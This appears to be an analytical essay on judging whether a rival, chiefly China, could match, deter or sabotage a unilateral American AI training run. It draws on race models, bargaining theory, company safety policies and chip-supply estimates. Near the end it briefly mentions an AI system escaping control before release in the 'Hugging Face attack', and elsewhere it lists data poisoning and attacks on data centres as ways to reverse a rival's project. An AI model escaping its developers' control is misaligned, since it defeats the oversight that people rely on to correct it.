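# Judging whether a rival can respond to a unilateral AI training run or deployment

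## What would count as a rival's response?

A company or government that leads in artificial intelligence can sometimes build a much stronger system without anyone's consent. Before it does so, it has reason to ask how its rivals could respond. They might build an equally good system, deter the project with threats, or sabotage it partway through. The leader has to estimate its rivals' abilities from incomplete evidence, as military staffs have long done with foreign armies. In AI, the evidence is mostly chips, data centres, tests of released models, and signs of copying or sabotage. Most public information concerns the United States and China, and American judgements of China are much better documented than Chinese judgements of the United States.

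Suppose an American company has the chips, electricity and money for a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) ten times larger than any before it. The company could start now, or it could wait to do more safety work or to give diplomats time to talk to Beijing. Starting would be a unilateral move. A party makes such a move when it begins a run that it expects to produce a much stronger AI system, or puts such a system to use, without its rival's agreement.

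People are already publicly debating something close to this choice. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should slow down and take enough time to make its models safe as it goes. But he concedes that the American lead over China limits how far the democracies can slow, as Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down*. President Trump opposes slowing, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Both men rely on some estimate of how fast China could catch up.

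### The rival AI deployment problem

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, described the situation from the worried actor's side. Belfield's "rival AI deployment problem" is the question of what an actor should do when it fears for its values or interests and has strong evidence, putting the probability above 75%, that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years.

He defines deployment broadly, as using AI in a way that affects the world. This includes releasing a system from a closed environment, acting on its recommendations, and merely starting a training run that will probably result in advanced AI. If starting such a run counts as deployment, a rival that wants to prevent deployment has to act before the run begins, when there is no model to test and little to observe except chips, buildings and power lines.

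Belfield gave the worried side three options. It can acquiesce, which avoids conflict but leaves it exposed to the other side's carelessness or misuse. It can seek an agreement before deployment on safety tests and permitted uses, though each side then needs a way to check that the other complies. Or it can threaten coercion, through sanctions, clandestine operations or even military strikes. A state can do this alone, but doing so risks an unintended war. Belfield thought a prior agreement might be the least bad option, but was unsure whether anyone could find a good enough way to check compliance.

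He also stated four assumptions: one advanced system arrives suddenly (though he found a gradual arrival more plausible), states are the main actors, some states are worried, and each state knows how far its rival's programme has got. He also doubted the last assumption. He noted that states have both overestimated and underestimated each other's weapons programmes, and that an AI project could go unnoticed in data centres that also run many other systems. Progress could outpace the agencies monitoring it, and their analysts could miss crucial signs because they lack specialist knowledge. He nevertheless set this difficulty aside and assumed that all sides had high confidence in their assessments.

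That simplification was reasonable for an essay about options, but it leaves out what a decision-maker has to work out first. The worried side cannot choose sensibly without knowing how close the other side is, and the side about to move needs to know the same about its rival, because it has to guess which options that rival really has.

### Matching, deterring and reversing

A rival's response capacity is its ability to match, deter or reverse a unilateral move, whether or not it intends to.

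Matching means building or obtaining a system of about the same ability. In June 2026, a cofounder of the Chinese developer Z.ai predicted on X that China would have a model on a par with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with alarming skill at cyberattacks, before the end of the year. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* called this roughly right, give or take a few months, and cited the Chinese model Kimi K3 as a sign of how close Chinese developers had come. A cofounder's prediction is weak evidence by itself, but people could try Kimi K3, and it changed opinion quickly. One of the hosts of ChinaTalk's podcast *Kimi and Xi* said its release had frightened American AI circles after months in which the United States seemed to be pulling away.

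Deterring means preventing the move with a credible threat made beforehand. The best-known AI example, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is still a proposal. Under it, rivals would discourage bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Reversing means undoing or delaying the move after it has begun. Belfield listed several ways to do that to an AI project, including attacking its servers or the power grid that supplies them, and planting corrupted material in its training data.

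A rival might use the same team of hackers to deter and to reverse. But a threat works only if the leader hears it and believes it before starting, while sabotage can succeed against a leader who had no idea it was possible. A rival that learns of a run only after it has started can no longer deter the start, though it may still be able to match or reverse the run.

These terms don't correspond one-to-one with Belfield's options. His coercion covers both deterring and reversing. Acquiescence is a choice not to respond, which even a rival with plenty of capacity might make. He hardly discusses matching, except when he mentions stealing a model to deploy it first. This is probably because he assumes a single system that arrives suddenly. If the first system decides the outcome, an equal one that arrives six months later is too late to help. When progress is gradual, matching is the usual response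 and happens all the time.

### What a rival can do and what it will do

Response capacity leaves out what the rival wants. This follows an old practice in military intelligence, which the CIA adopted for its own estimates. Smith's *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, published in the agency's in-house journal in January 1956, defined a foreign capability as a course of action within a nation's power that would affect American security if taken. Smith separated this from prediction, which he considered necessary but much riskier.

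He argued for starting with capability mainly because analysts can usually establish physical limits fairly well but can rarely do the same for political or psychological ones. He observed that few people would have judged Tito, the communist ruler of Yugoslavia, psychologically capable of turning against Stalin before it happened. So he advised analysts to dismiss many physically possible actions as improbable but none as impossible. The argument applies fairly well to AI. The number of advanced chips in China is hard to find out, but there is a true number, and better evidence brings estimates closer to it. China's leaders, however, may not have decided themselves whether they would order an attack on an American data centre.

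Smith also distinguished gross capability, which is what a nation could do if nobody opposed it, from net capability, which is what it could do against the opposition it would probably meet. A Chinese developer's gross capability to match a training run includes every chip it owns or rents, but its net capability is smaller if Washington can shut off the rented ones. If both sides grow in the same proportion, each gains gross capability but neither gains net capability, so a huge new data centre in one country means little without a comparison with construction in the other.

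Assessments may also start from capacity because intelligence agencies are good at counting things. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Yarhi-Milo (2013) used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how British officials read Nazi Germany and how two American administrations read the Soviet Union. Her evidence best supported the view that agencies give priority to an adversary's military inventory and infer its intentions from it, while political leaders put more weight on vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings. A president may therefore give less weight to a careful count of a rival's chips than to a good meeting with its leader.

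Either starting point can mislead. Lin's *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace* argues that analysts of cyberattack tend to assume the worst case when hard information is scarce, and analysts of secret AI projects probably do the same. Starting from intentions can instead lead analysts to underestimate a threat. According to the Israeli think tank JISS, Israeli analysts before 7 October 2023 widely believed that Hamas was deterred and busy with governing. They interpreted the warning signs in light of that belief, although Israeli intelligence reportedly already had a detailed Hamas attack plan.

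Capacity and intention are also harder to separate for AI than for tanks. Chips that serve customers today could be training a model next month if a manager or a minister ordered it. What China could match depends on whether its chips are spread among competing firms or pooled by the government. An estimate of its capacity therefore includes an assumption about how much effort it would make, which depends on its intentions.

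### Lag and response time

The figure people quote most often about China is its lag, the time by which a rival's measured ability trails the leader's. In May 2026 Axios' *AI+ Government* reported a US Commerce Department analysis that put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, meaning the most capable American AI systems at the time. Chan's written testimony to a House committee in April 2026 said "several months or more". The research group Epoch finds an average of about seven months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which would add about two. Epoch dates models by their public release, and American developers often keep their best models in-house for months.

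These numbers agree fairly well, but the leader needs to know the response time, which is how long a rival would take to match one particular move after learning of it. A lag describes past models, trained at past sizes and with whatever help the rival had then.

The difference shows up most plainly in chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, so that a chip with half the computing power of Nvidia's H100 counts as half a unit. The minimum length of a run is then roughly

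$$\text{days} = \frac{\text{training compute}}{\text{H100-equivalents} \times \text{operations per unit per day}}$$

In a hypothetical case, the leader's last model needed 30,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, or 3 million chip-days. A rival with 50,000 H100-equivalents to spare could repeat that computation in 60 days. If the rival nevertheless lags by six months, it spends the other four months working out methods, preparing data and testing. Now the leader starts a run ten times as large, at 30 million chip-days (about 10²⁷ operations if each H100-equivalent sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ per second). The same rival would need 600 days for the computation alone, and about two years with the other work included. Until the leader's new model appears, published tests could still show a lag of six months.

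The rival could shorten this by buying more chips or by getting the same result from less compute. It could also take longer if it needs those chips to serve its customers. The shortage is real. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, who in May 2025 called limited computing resources the most severe problem.

A rival can respond faster by copying. If the leader releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, a rival with enough hardware to run it can match it within days. Stealing the parameters would have much the same effect. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, gives a less complete copy but can still spare a rival much of the leader's work. If it captures the ability in question, the response might take weeks.

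ChinaTalk tried to estimate how much China gains by following. It started with the think tank IFP's estimate that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the seven-month lag that Epoch measures, which is encouraging, though the evidence on distillation is thin and the match could be a coincidence. If the estimate is roughly right, Epoch's lag already includes the benefit of having American models to learn from. A company that trained a powerful system and used it only in-house would withhold much of that benefit, so its rival could take far longer to respond than the lag suggests. Secrecy would also delay the start of the rival's response.

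### Companies and states

Belfield assumed that states make the decisions, but in the United States, for now, companies decide on most training runs. A company judging a competitor faces a narrower question, which is almost entirely whether the competitor can match what it does. The competitor can train a bigger model, hire away staff or buy the same data, but it cannot lawfully threaten or sabotage anyone's data centre. *Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, an article in the same 1956 issue as Smith's, already counted market analysis as a form of intelligence work because it covers what other firms and their products may do.

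Prior agreement is in one respect harder for companies than for states, because some of the coordination that would help companies slow down together is "legally challenging", as Amodei put it, and needs government support.

A state judging another state has to consider every kind of response and add up capacity across firms, since a government might pool what its companies hold separately. The most realistic case today involves both companies and a state. An American company starts a run, a Chinese company tries to match it, and the Chinese state could deter or reverse it. A developer that studied only its competitor's models would overlook the Chinese state, which is best placed to stop the run.

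Companies also publish judgements of their foreign rivals, and they have a stake in the conclusions. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic claimed that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute. According to The Decoder, the paper cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei reaches only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures may well be correct, but Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and was arguing for stricter export controls at the time, so they are worth checking against sources with less to gain. Government estimates need the same care. The Commerce Department measured DeepSeek's lag, and it also administers the chip controls that are supposed to preserve that lag.

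## How does a rival's capacity to respond change the decision?

A leader gains less from a unilateral move if its rival can match it quickly. If an American company trains a much stronger model and a Chinese developer has an equal one six months later, the company gets six months of extra sales, and the United States gets six months of whatever military or scientific use it can make of the model. The company and the country may both have accepted a poorly tested system in exchange for that lead. The gain is much larger if the Chinese developer needs five years to catch up.

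A weak rival makes the move more attractive, but only up to a point. A rival that cannot match the move can still try to stop it by force, and has more reason to. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all mental work. It argues that if such a system gave its owner a decisive military advantage, other states would rationally treat the project as a threat to their existence and might attack it. It allows a few exceptions, including when the adversaries believe they can still win the race.

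*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes a similar point about reassurance. A state that expects to catch up needs to trust the leader's promises only until it does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that losing is much less frightening if the winner cannot dominate everyone else and the losers may eventually catch up. This reasoning concerns a situation that has never occurred, and researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack would be, but the direction of the effect seems right.

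### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. The leader gains 1 unit for every month of the rival's response time. Haste costs it 10 units, because it skips some testing. Forcible retaliation would cost 100 units, and it becomes more likely the longer the rival would need to catch up. The expected value of moving is then

$$\text{value} = \text{response time in months} - 10 - 100 \times \text{probability of retaliation}$$

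| Response time | Probability of retaliation | Gain | Cost of haste | Expected cost of retaliation | Value of moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1% | 6 | 10 | 1 | −5 |
| 24 months | 10% | 24 | 10 | 10 | +4 |
| 60 months | 80% | 60 | 10 | 80 | −30 |

Only the 24-month rival is worth moving against. With a 6-month rival, the gain is smaller than the loss from haste. With a 60-month rival, the gain is ten times as large, but the likely retaliation outweighs it. If haste lost the leader 15 units instead of 10, moving against any of these rivals would leave it worse off.

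A leader that estimates 24 months when the true figure is 6 expects to gain 4 units but loses 5. If the true figure is 60, it loses 30. A leader that estimates 6 months when the true figure is 24 does not proceed, and misses a gain of 4. Underrating the rival therefore has very different consequences from overrating it, and with these numbers the worst error is failing to see how desperate a weak rival would be.

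Even a small doubt about the response time can make the expected value of moving negative. If the leader is fairly sure that the response time is 24 months but puts a 12% chance on 60, the expected value is slightly negative. It would take about a 45% chance of a 6-month response to have the same effect. The average response time can also be misleading. If 6, 24 and 60 months are equally likely, the mean is 30 months, which is close to the profitable 24-month case, but the expected value of moving is about −10.

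The example is crude in at least two ways. It assumes that retaliation depends on the true response time, but a real rival would act on its belief about whether it could catch up, which might be wrong. It also assumes that the leader must rush, but a leader with five years before its rival can respond could use part of that time to work on safety.

The hostility between the two sides also affects how steeply the danger rises with the gap. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study published by the research organisation GovAI, models a laggard deciding whether to use a risky technology. If the sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, it holds off unless it catches up with the leader.

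### Race models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which a rival's strength affects how carefully everyone works. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

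A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, teams differ a lot in ability, so skipping precautions gains a team little by comparison.

Armstrong and his coauthors looked for the equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would want to depart alone. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the answer depends on the gap Δ between the two best teams. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can only overtake it by going just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when

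$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader chooses the highest safety level, up to a maximum of 1, that does not tempt the second team to overtake. With maximum enmity and a gap of 0.2, that level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team assumes it is probably ahead and works carefully. Only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. At least when μ is large, that is less common than two teams being closely matched in capability. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 4, the formulas give a disaster risk of about 23% when all capabilities are known, 8% when each team knows only its own, and zero when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

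Armstrong and colleagues called this an information hazard, a case in which people would be better off not knowing something. But more information can also lower the risk. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is about 42% when every team knows everything and 56% when each team knows only about itself.

The assumption that the best score always wins is a strong one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped it and left room for luck. In their model of two states, a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability

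$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-m\,d)}$$

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and his coauthors.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, as in the older model, ignorance of all capabilities is never more dangerous than private knowledge. Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on *m*. For the values they plotted, it is more dangerous when *m* is above about 6 and safer below that. When *m* is low, luck mostly decides the winner, so two states that know they are level have little reason to cut corners. With public knowledge, a hopelessly weak state also knows how weak it is, so it doesn't gamble. When *m* is high, the race is decisive, and two states that know they are level also know that the smallest shortcut could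 win.

Emery-Xu and his coauthors offered historical illustrations of their model. The Soviet launch of Sputnik showed the United States that it was slightly behind, and President Eisenhower sped up a satellite programme he had not treated as urgent. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race with its rivals. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible but don't test the model, since the researchers concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify.

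In their basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In one extension, the loser's tests can cause one too, so each side benefits less from its own care and takes less care. A rival that rushes to match a unilateral move adds its own risk of an accident, which the leader cannot remove by being careful.

### Private information and war

Neither race model includes an attack. The usual starting point for analyzing one is Fearon's 1995 paper. *Rationalist Explanations for War* examines why rational states ever fight when fighting is so wasteful. Suppose two states are dividing $100. They can fight for all of it at a cost of $20 each, with even chances of winning. War is then worth $30 to each, so both do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than $30.

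Such a split may not exist if the two states disagree about their strength. If each is sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Fearon argued that rational states could only disagree like this if they had private information, for example about their weapons or plans. They could avoid the war by sharing that information. But a weak state gains by exaggerating its strength, and a strong one may want to hide its plans, so neither can just believe what the other says. He concluded that a lack of information doesn't fully explain war, because one also has to explain why states don't disclose what they know.

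Fearon also described a version that closely resembles a unilateral move. One state changes the situation on its own, and the other either accepts the change or fights. If the first state knows how much the second will tolerate, it takes exactly that much. If it doesn't know, it has to choose between a modest gain and a larger one that might start a war.

Some invented figures added to his example show why a sensible leader might take the risk. The leader believes there is an 80% chance that war would cost its rival $20, in which case the rival would settle for $30. There is a 20% chance that war would cost the rival only $5, in which case the rival would fight rather than accept less than $45. The leader can safely take $55. If it takes $70, it has an 80% chance of keeping the money and a 20% chance of a war worth $30 to it. The average is $62, so a leader that cares only about the average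 would take the $70, though with better knowledge of the rival it could have avoided the risk of war.

The other cause of war that Fearon identified is that states may be unable to commit themselves to keep a bargain, and knowledge doesn't help with this. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, applies both causes to superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more serious. The 60-month rival in the worked example may know everything about the leader's project and still want to attack it, because the rival cannot be sure what the leader will do once dominant. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If AI makes a state far stronger than everyone else, that state may be able to break a promise without the serious consequences it would face today.

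### When the leader prefers to pause

A leader may also decide to stop out of self-interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that each choose to race or pause. In the model, pausing is completely safe. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's strength, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. They based that percentage loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

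A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If control is lost, both states lose *C*, which can be greater than 1. In their basic form, the older race models fix the value of a disaster at 0, so they have no separate term for how bad it is.

If the rival pauses, the leader prefers to pause as well when

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)P_{\text{lose}}-1$$

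Here *e* is Euler's number, *s* is 0.85, and *P*<sub>lose</sub> is the leader's chance of losing if both make the same choice. The rival's condition is the same, except that it uses the leader's chance of winning instead of losing. The uncertainty σ determines how much a lead counts. Roussel and his coauthors also derived higher thresholds for pausing while the other side races.

Two equal states in a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with σ = 0.1 will both race if they think a loss of control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If that ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause and otherwise races. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, so more uncertainty makes equal states more willing to pause.

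If the leader has a wide advantage of 0.3, twice what racing adds, and σ is again 0.1, the leader now pauses at any value of *C*, even if the rival races, because it will probably win anyway. The rival still races against a paused leader unless *C* is above about 3.9. More uncertainty slightly weakens the case for pausing here. At σ = 0.2, the leader races against a racing rival if it puts *C* below about 0.15, because it is less sure that its lead will hold.

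Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, and conclude that certainty encourages racing. That reading is doubtful, because one of the two states always wins in their equations. σ equals 1/*m*, the inverse of decisiveness in the model by Emery-Xu and his coauthors, so it measures the role of luck. The preprint has not been peer reviewed and, like the race models, it leaves out sabotage and war.

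### Is it safer to know a rival's strength?

Modellers disagree about whether it helps for rivals to know each other's strength. Armstrong and his coauthors thought this knowledge mostly made things worse. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that public knowledge helps unless the race is very decisive. Fearon treated hidden strength as a cause of war, which implies that credible disclosure should help, except where the main problem is that rivals can't commit to an agreement. Roussel and his coauthors didn't model uncertainty about the gap between rivals, but they conjectured, following Armstrong, that more uncertainty would make a moratorium easier to sustain.

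Fearon and the race modellers disagree less than they seem to, because he is worried about war and they are worried about accidents. The same disclosure could make war less likely and accidents more likely. If the United States and China learned that their programmes were level, neither would start a conflict out of false confidence, but both might cut corners to get ahead.

People still disagree about how much a small lead matters. So far a lead of several months has given American developers better products but has given no one a decisive military advantage. That suggests the race has low decisiveness, which makes openness safer. People who expect AI to speed up its own development think a few months will eventually matter far more. If they are right, openness could become dangerous late in the race, when governments want information most.

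In the race models, everyone learns everyone's capability and knows that the others have learned it too, whereas an intelligence agency usually tries to learn about a rival without being noticed. In the worked example, a leader that considers all three response times equally likely should stay put, which has a value of zero. If it could secretly learn the true response time, it would move only against the 24-month rival and gain about 1.3 units on average. Knowing more can't make the leader worse off, as long as the rival doesn't find out and change its behaviour.

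### Company policies that depend on a rival

Developers have written similar judgements into their safety policies. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, weakened the company's promise to pause when safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

There is a reasonable argument for this condition, because if a competitor is a few weeks behind, a pause by the leader mostly changes who builds the dangerous system first. The leader that pauses in the model by Roussel and his coauthors also has a comfortable lead. But the condition means the promise doesn't apply when the race is close, which is when Armstrong and his coauthors found the greatest danger. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in continuing, which gives it a reason to judge its lead too small to justify a pause.

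OpenAI took a different approach in its revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which let it adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that this would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also committed to keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

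A release is much easier to observe than a lead, so outsiders can more readily check whether OpenAI's condition has been met. The justification is strongest for misuse, because withholding help with a cyberattack achieves little if anyone can already get the same help from a competitor's model. It is weaker for loss of control, because a second poorly controlled system adds its own danger to that of the first.

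### How much slowdown a lead permits

In September 2026, Amodei's call for a slowdown raised the question for the United States as a whole. He wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since roughly that summer. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quoted his hope for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He believed developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they used the time to get AI systems to behave as intended.

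He attached the condition that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. To prevent this, he backed restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. These would lengthen China's response time and leave more room to slow down.

The United States may have little room to slow down. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, put the American lead over China at about six months in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). If China kept up its pace, a one-year American delay would turn that lead into a six-month deficit, and a two-year delay would leave the United States eighteen months behind.

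The usual objection to slowing down is that it would give a rival the advantage. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made this objection in 2025 to a broader proposal to prohibit superintelligence, saying it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". President Trump's reply to Amodei rested on much the same fear. Alberto, however, argued in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China was too far behind for a slowdown to threaten Western dominance.

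ChinaTalk questioned the objection's assumption that Chinese developers would keep up their pace. It compared them to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding close behind another, because they learn from American models, copy methods that already work and train on similar data more cheaply. It estimated that without this help they would be thirteen to fourteen months behind, about twice the present lag. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to learn from and copy.

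The effect depends on how the Americans slow down. One way is to limit the compute that developers use, or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expected this to shrink the lead substantially but probably not eliminate it, because each step in capability needs a multiple of the compute used for the last one. By the estimate in the previous section, 16 times as much compute is worth about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so halving American compute would shorten the lead by roughly three months, and cutting it to a tenth would shorten it by roughly eleven.

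The other way is for companies to hold finished models back for longer. If copying and similar help move China forward by about six months, delaying releases by six months would leave it with roughly six months fewer new models to learn from, and the true gap might stay the same or even grow. But ChinaTalk acknowledged that this isn't really slowing down, since capabilities would keep growing inside the companies. The delay would give testers more time before the public got a model, but it would do little about the danger of an AI system escaping control before release, as happened in the Hugging Face attack that alarmed Amodei.

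Even on ChinaTalk's figures, a one-year delay barely fits within the lead, and a two-year delay exceeds it. Even one year may be too long, because Chinese developers could keep learning from American models already released. Beijing's view of the slowdown also matters. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. That reading is understandable, since Amodei also supports tighter controls on chips.

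Some who want a slowdown think spending the lead is inadequate. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a speed limit that Amodei proposed in his second essay on the subject, published at the end of November. The limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) objected that Amodei seemed to think a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. Lifland believed that making them that small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

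He wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it was serious, and then to negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then only at the slowest pace that avoided losing. That fallback depends on response time as much as Amodei's plan does, because the Americans would have to know what that pace was.

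*The IAEA Solution*, another modelling study published by GovAI, describes a bargain that might hold without outside enforcement, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, whether the rivals can avoid a race depends on the size of the gap between them.

Sullivan doubted that China was ready to agree on a slower pace, though he expected the two countries would eventually have to negotiate. He still considered six months a material lead, but he didn't take it as a reason to hurry. He said that perhaps the most important race was to avoid a race to the bottom in which neither side would take the necessary steps on safety. Ylli Bajraktari, who appeared with him and heads a think tank on American technological competitiveness, also thought the Americans were ahead on the best models. But he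 called the race increasingly "neck and neck" and urged the United States to work more aggressively with its allies to build a shared set of technologies.

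## What do chips and data centres show about a rival's capacity to match a training run?

Whether a leader races or slows down, it needs some idea of how soon its rival could match a new model. Of the factors that determine this, hardware is the one outsiders can count. Training a model requires chips, and chips leave traces in sales figures, customs records and satellite pictures.

The compute that a developer can put into a run is

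$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{share of peak achieved} \times \text{time}$$

Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision that developers commonly use for training. In practice, chips run well below their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. If an H100 achieves 40% of its peak for 100 days, it performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. A 100-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 145,000 H100s, and a run ten times as large needs about 1.45 million.

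According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the Tennessee data centre of that name held about 1.11 million H100-equivalents in August 2026, enough to finish the larger run in roughly 130 days. A rival with fewer chips can take longer. With half of the 1.45 million H100-equivalents, for example, it would need 200 days. But if the rival's chips reach only 20% of their peak performance, it needs twice as many chips to finish in the same time.

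H100-equivalents can be slightly misleading. Epoch and ChinaTalk both calculate them from 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A chip that is relatively good at 8-bit work therefore looks stronger than it would be in a 16-bit run. A developer that does most of its training at 8 bits might need little more than half as many chips as one that trains at 16 bits.

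### Better methods reduce the number of chips

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. If these gains in algorithmic efficiency cut the compute needed to a third each year, a rival that started the larger run a year from now would need about 480,000 chips instead of 1.45 million.

The threefold rate is an assumption, and the true rate is hard to measure because new models also differ from old ones in size and data. The rival would need about 720,000 chips with a twofold gain and about 290,000 with a fivefold gain. It would also have to discover or learn the better methods, which is harder if the leader keeps them secret.

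These gains can make it sensible for a weak rival to wait. A rival with 100,000 chips would need almost four years to complete the larger run if it started today and kept to today's methods. If it waited a year for better methods, it would finish about 850 days from today. A rival with 480,000 chips could finish in 300 days by starting at once, so waiting would only delay it. The calculation shows how soon a rival could match one particular model. The leader's methods also improve, so it may have a better model by then.

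### Counting China's chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried in April 2026 to count every AI chip that Chinese organisations could use. Its analyst, Aqib Zakaria, grouped the chips by how China had obtained them.

| Source of supply | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
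| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Renting abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The larger run would use about half of China's median estimated chip supply for 100 days. It would use 30% of the supply at the top of the estimated range and 80% at the bottom. China therefore probably had enough chips to match such a run, but only by diverting a very large share of them from other work.

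Zakaria was most confident about legal imports, because the sellers are public companies whose filings reveal much about them. The largest item is Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with American export controls. Chinese buyers got about 1.5 million H20s, but these count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. It moves data to and from memory quickly, though, and Zakaria thought it arguably better than an H100 at serving users. Nearly half of China's legally imported compute is in H20s, which are poorly suited to training.

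Huawei made more than three quarters of the Chinese-produced compute. Zakaria could also use company reports for these chips, but was much less sure that the chips perform as advertised.

His colleague Nick Corvino separately estimated how much compute China's AI industry would need for the work it was doing. ChinaTalk reported that he also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though he admitted that his method involved more guesswork. Both estimates are rough, so they could easily agree by luck.

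An official figure gives some further support to Zakaria's estimate, which is equivalent to 1.8 million H100s without rented chips. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the government counts 16-bit operations, this equals about 1.6 million H100s, since each performs about one petaflop (10¹⁵ operations per second). But the government may be using another precision, and it isn't clear whether its figure includes smuggled chips.

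### Smuggled chips

Chip smugglers don't disclose their sales, so analysts have to rely on the cases that come to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) examined both the sellers and the buyers of smuggled chips.

Epoch estimated smuggling from the export side by listing alleged cases from indictments and news investigations, which added up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 90% of that total comes from two cases, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Most of the allegations remain unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch adjusted for that, then scaled the figure up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess was that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, though it considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The guess was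 based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

At the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumed that between 38 and 150 dealers each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers.

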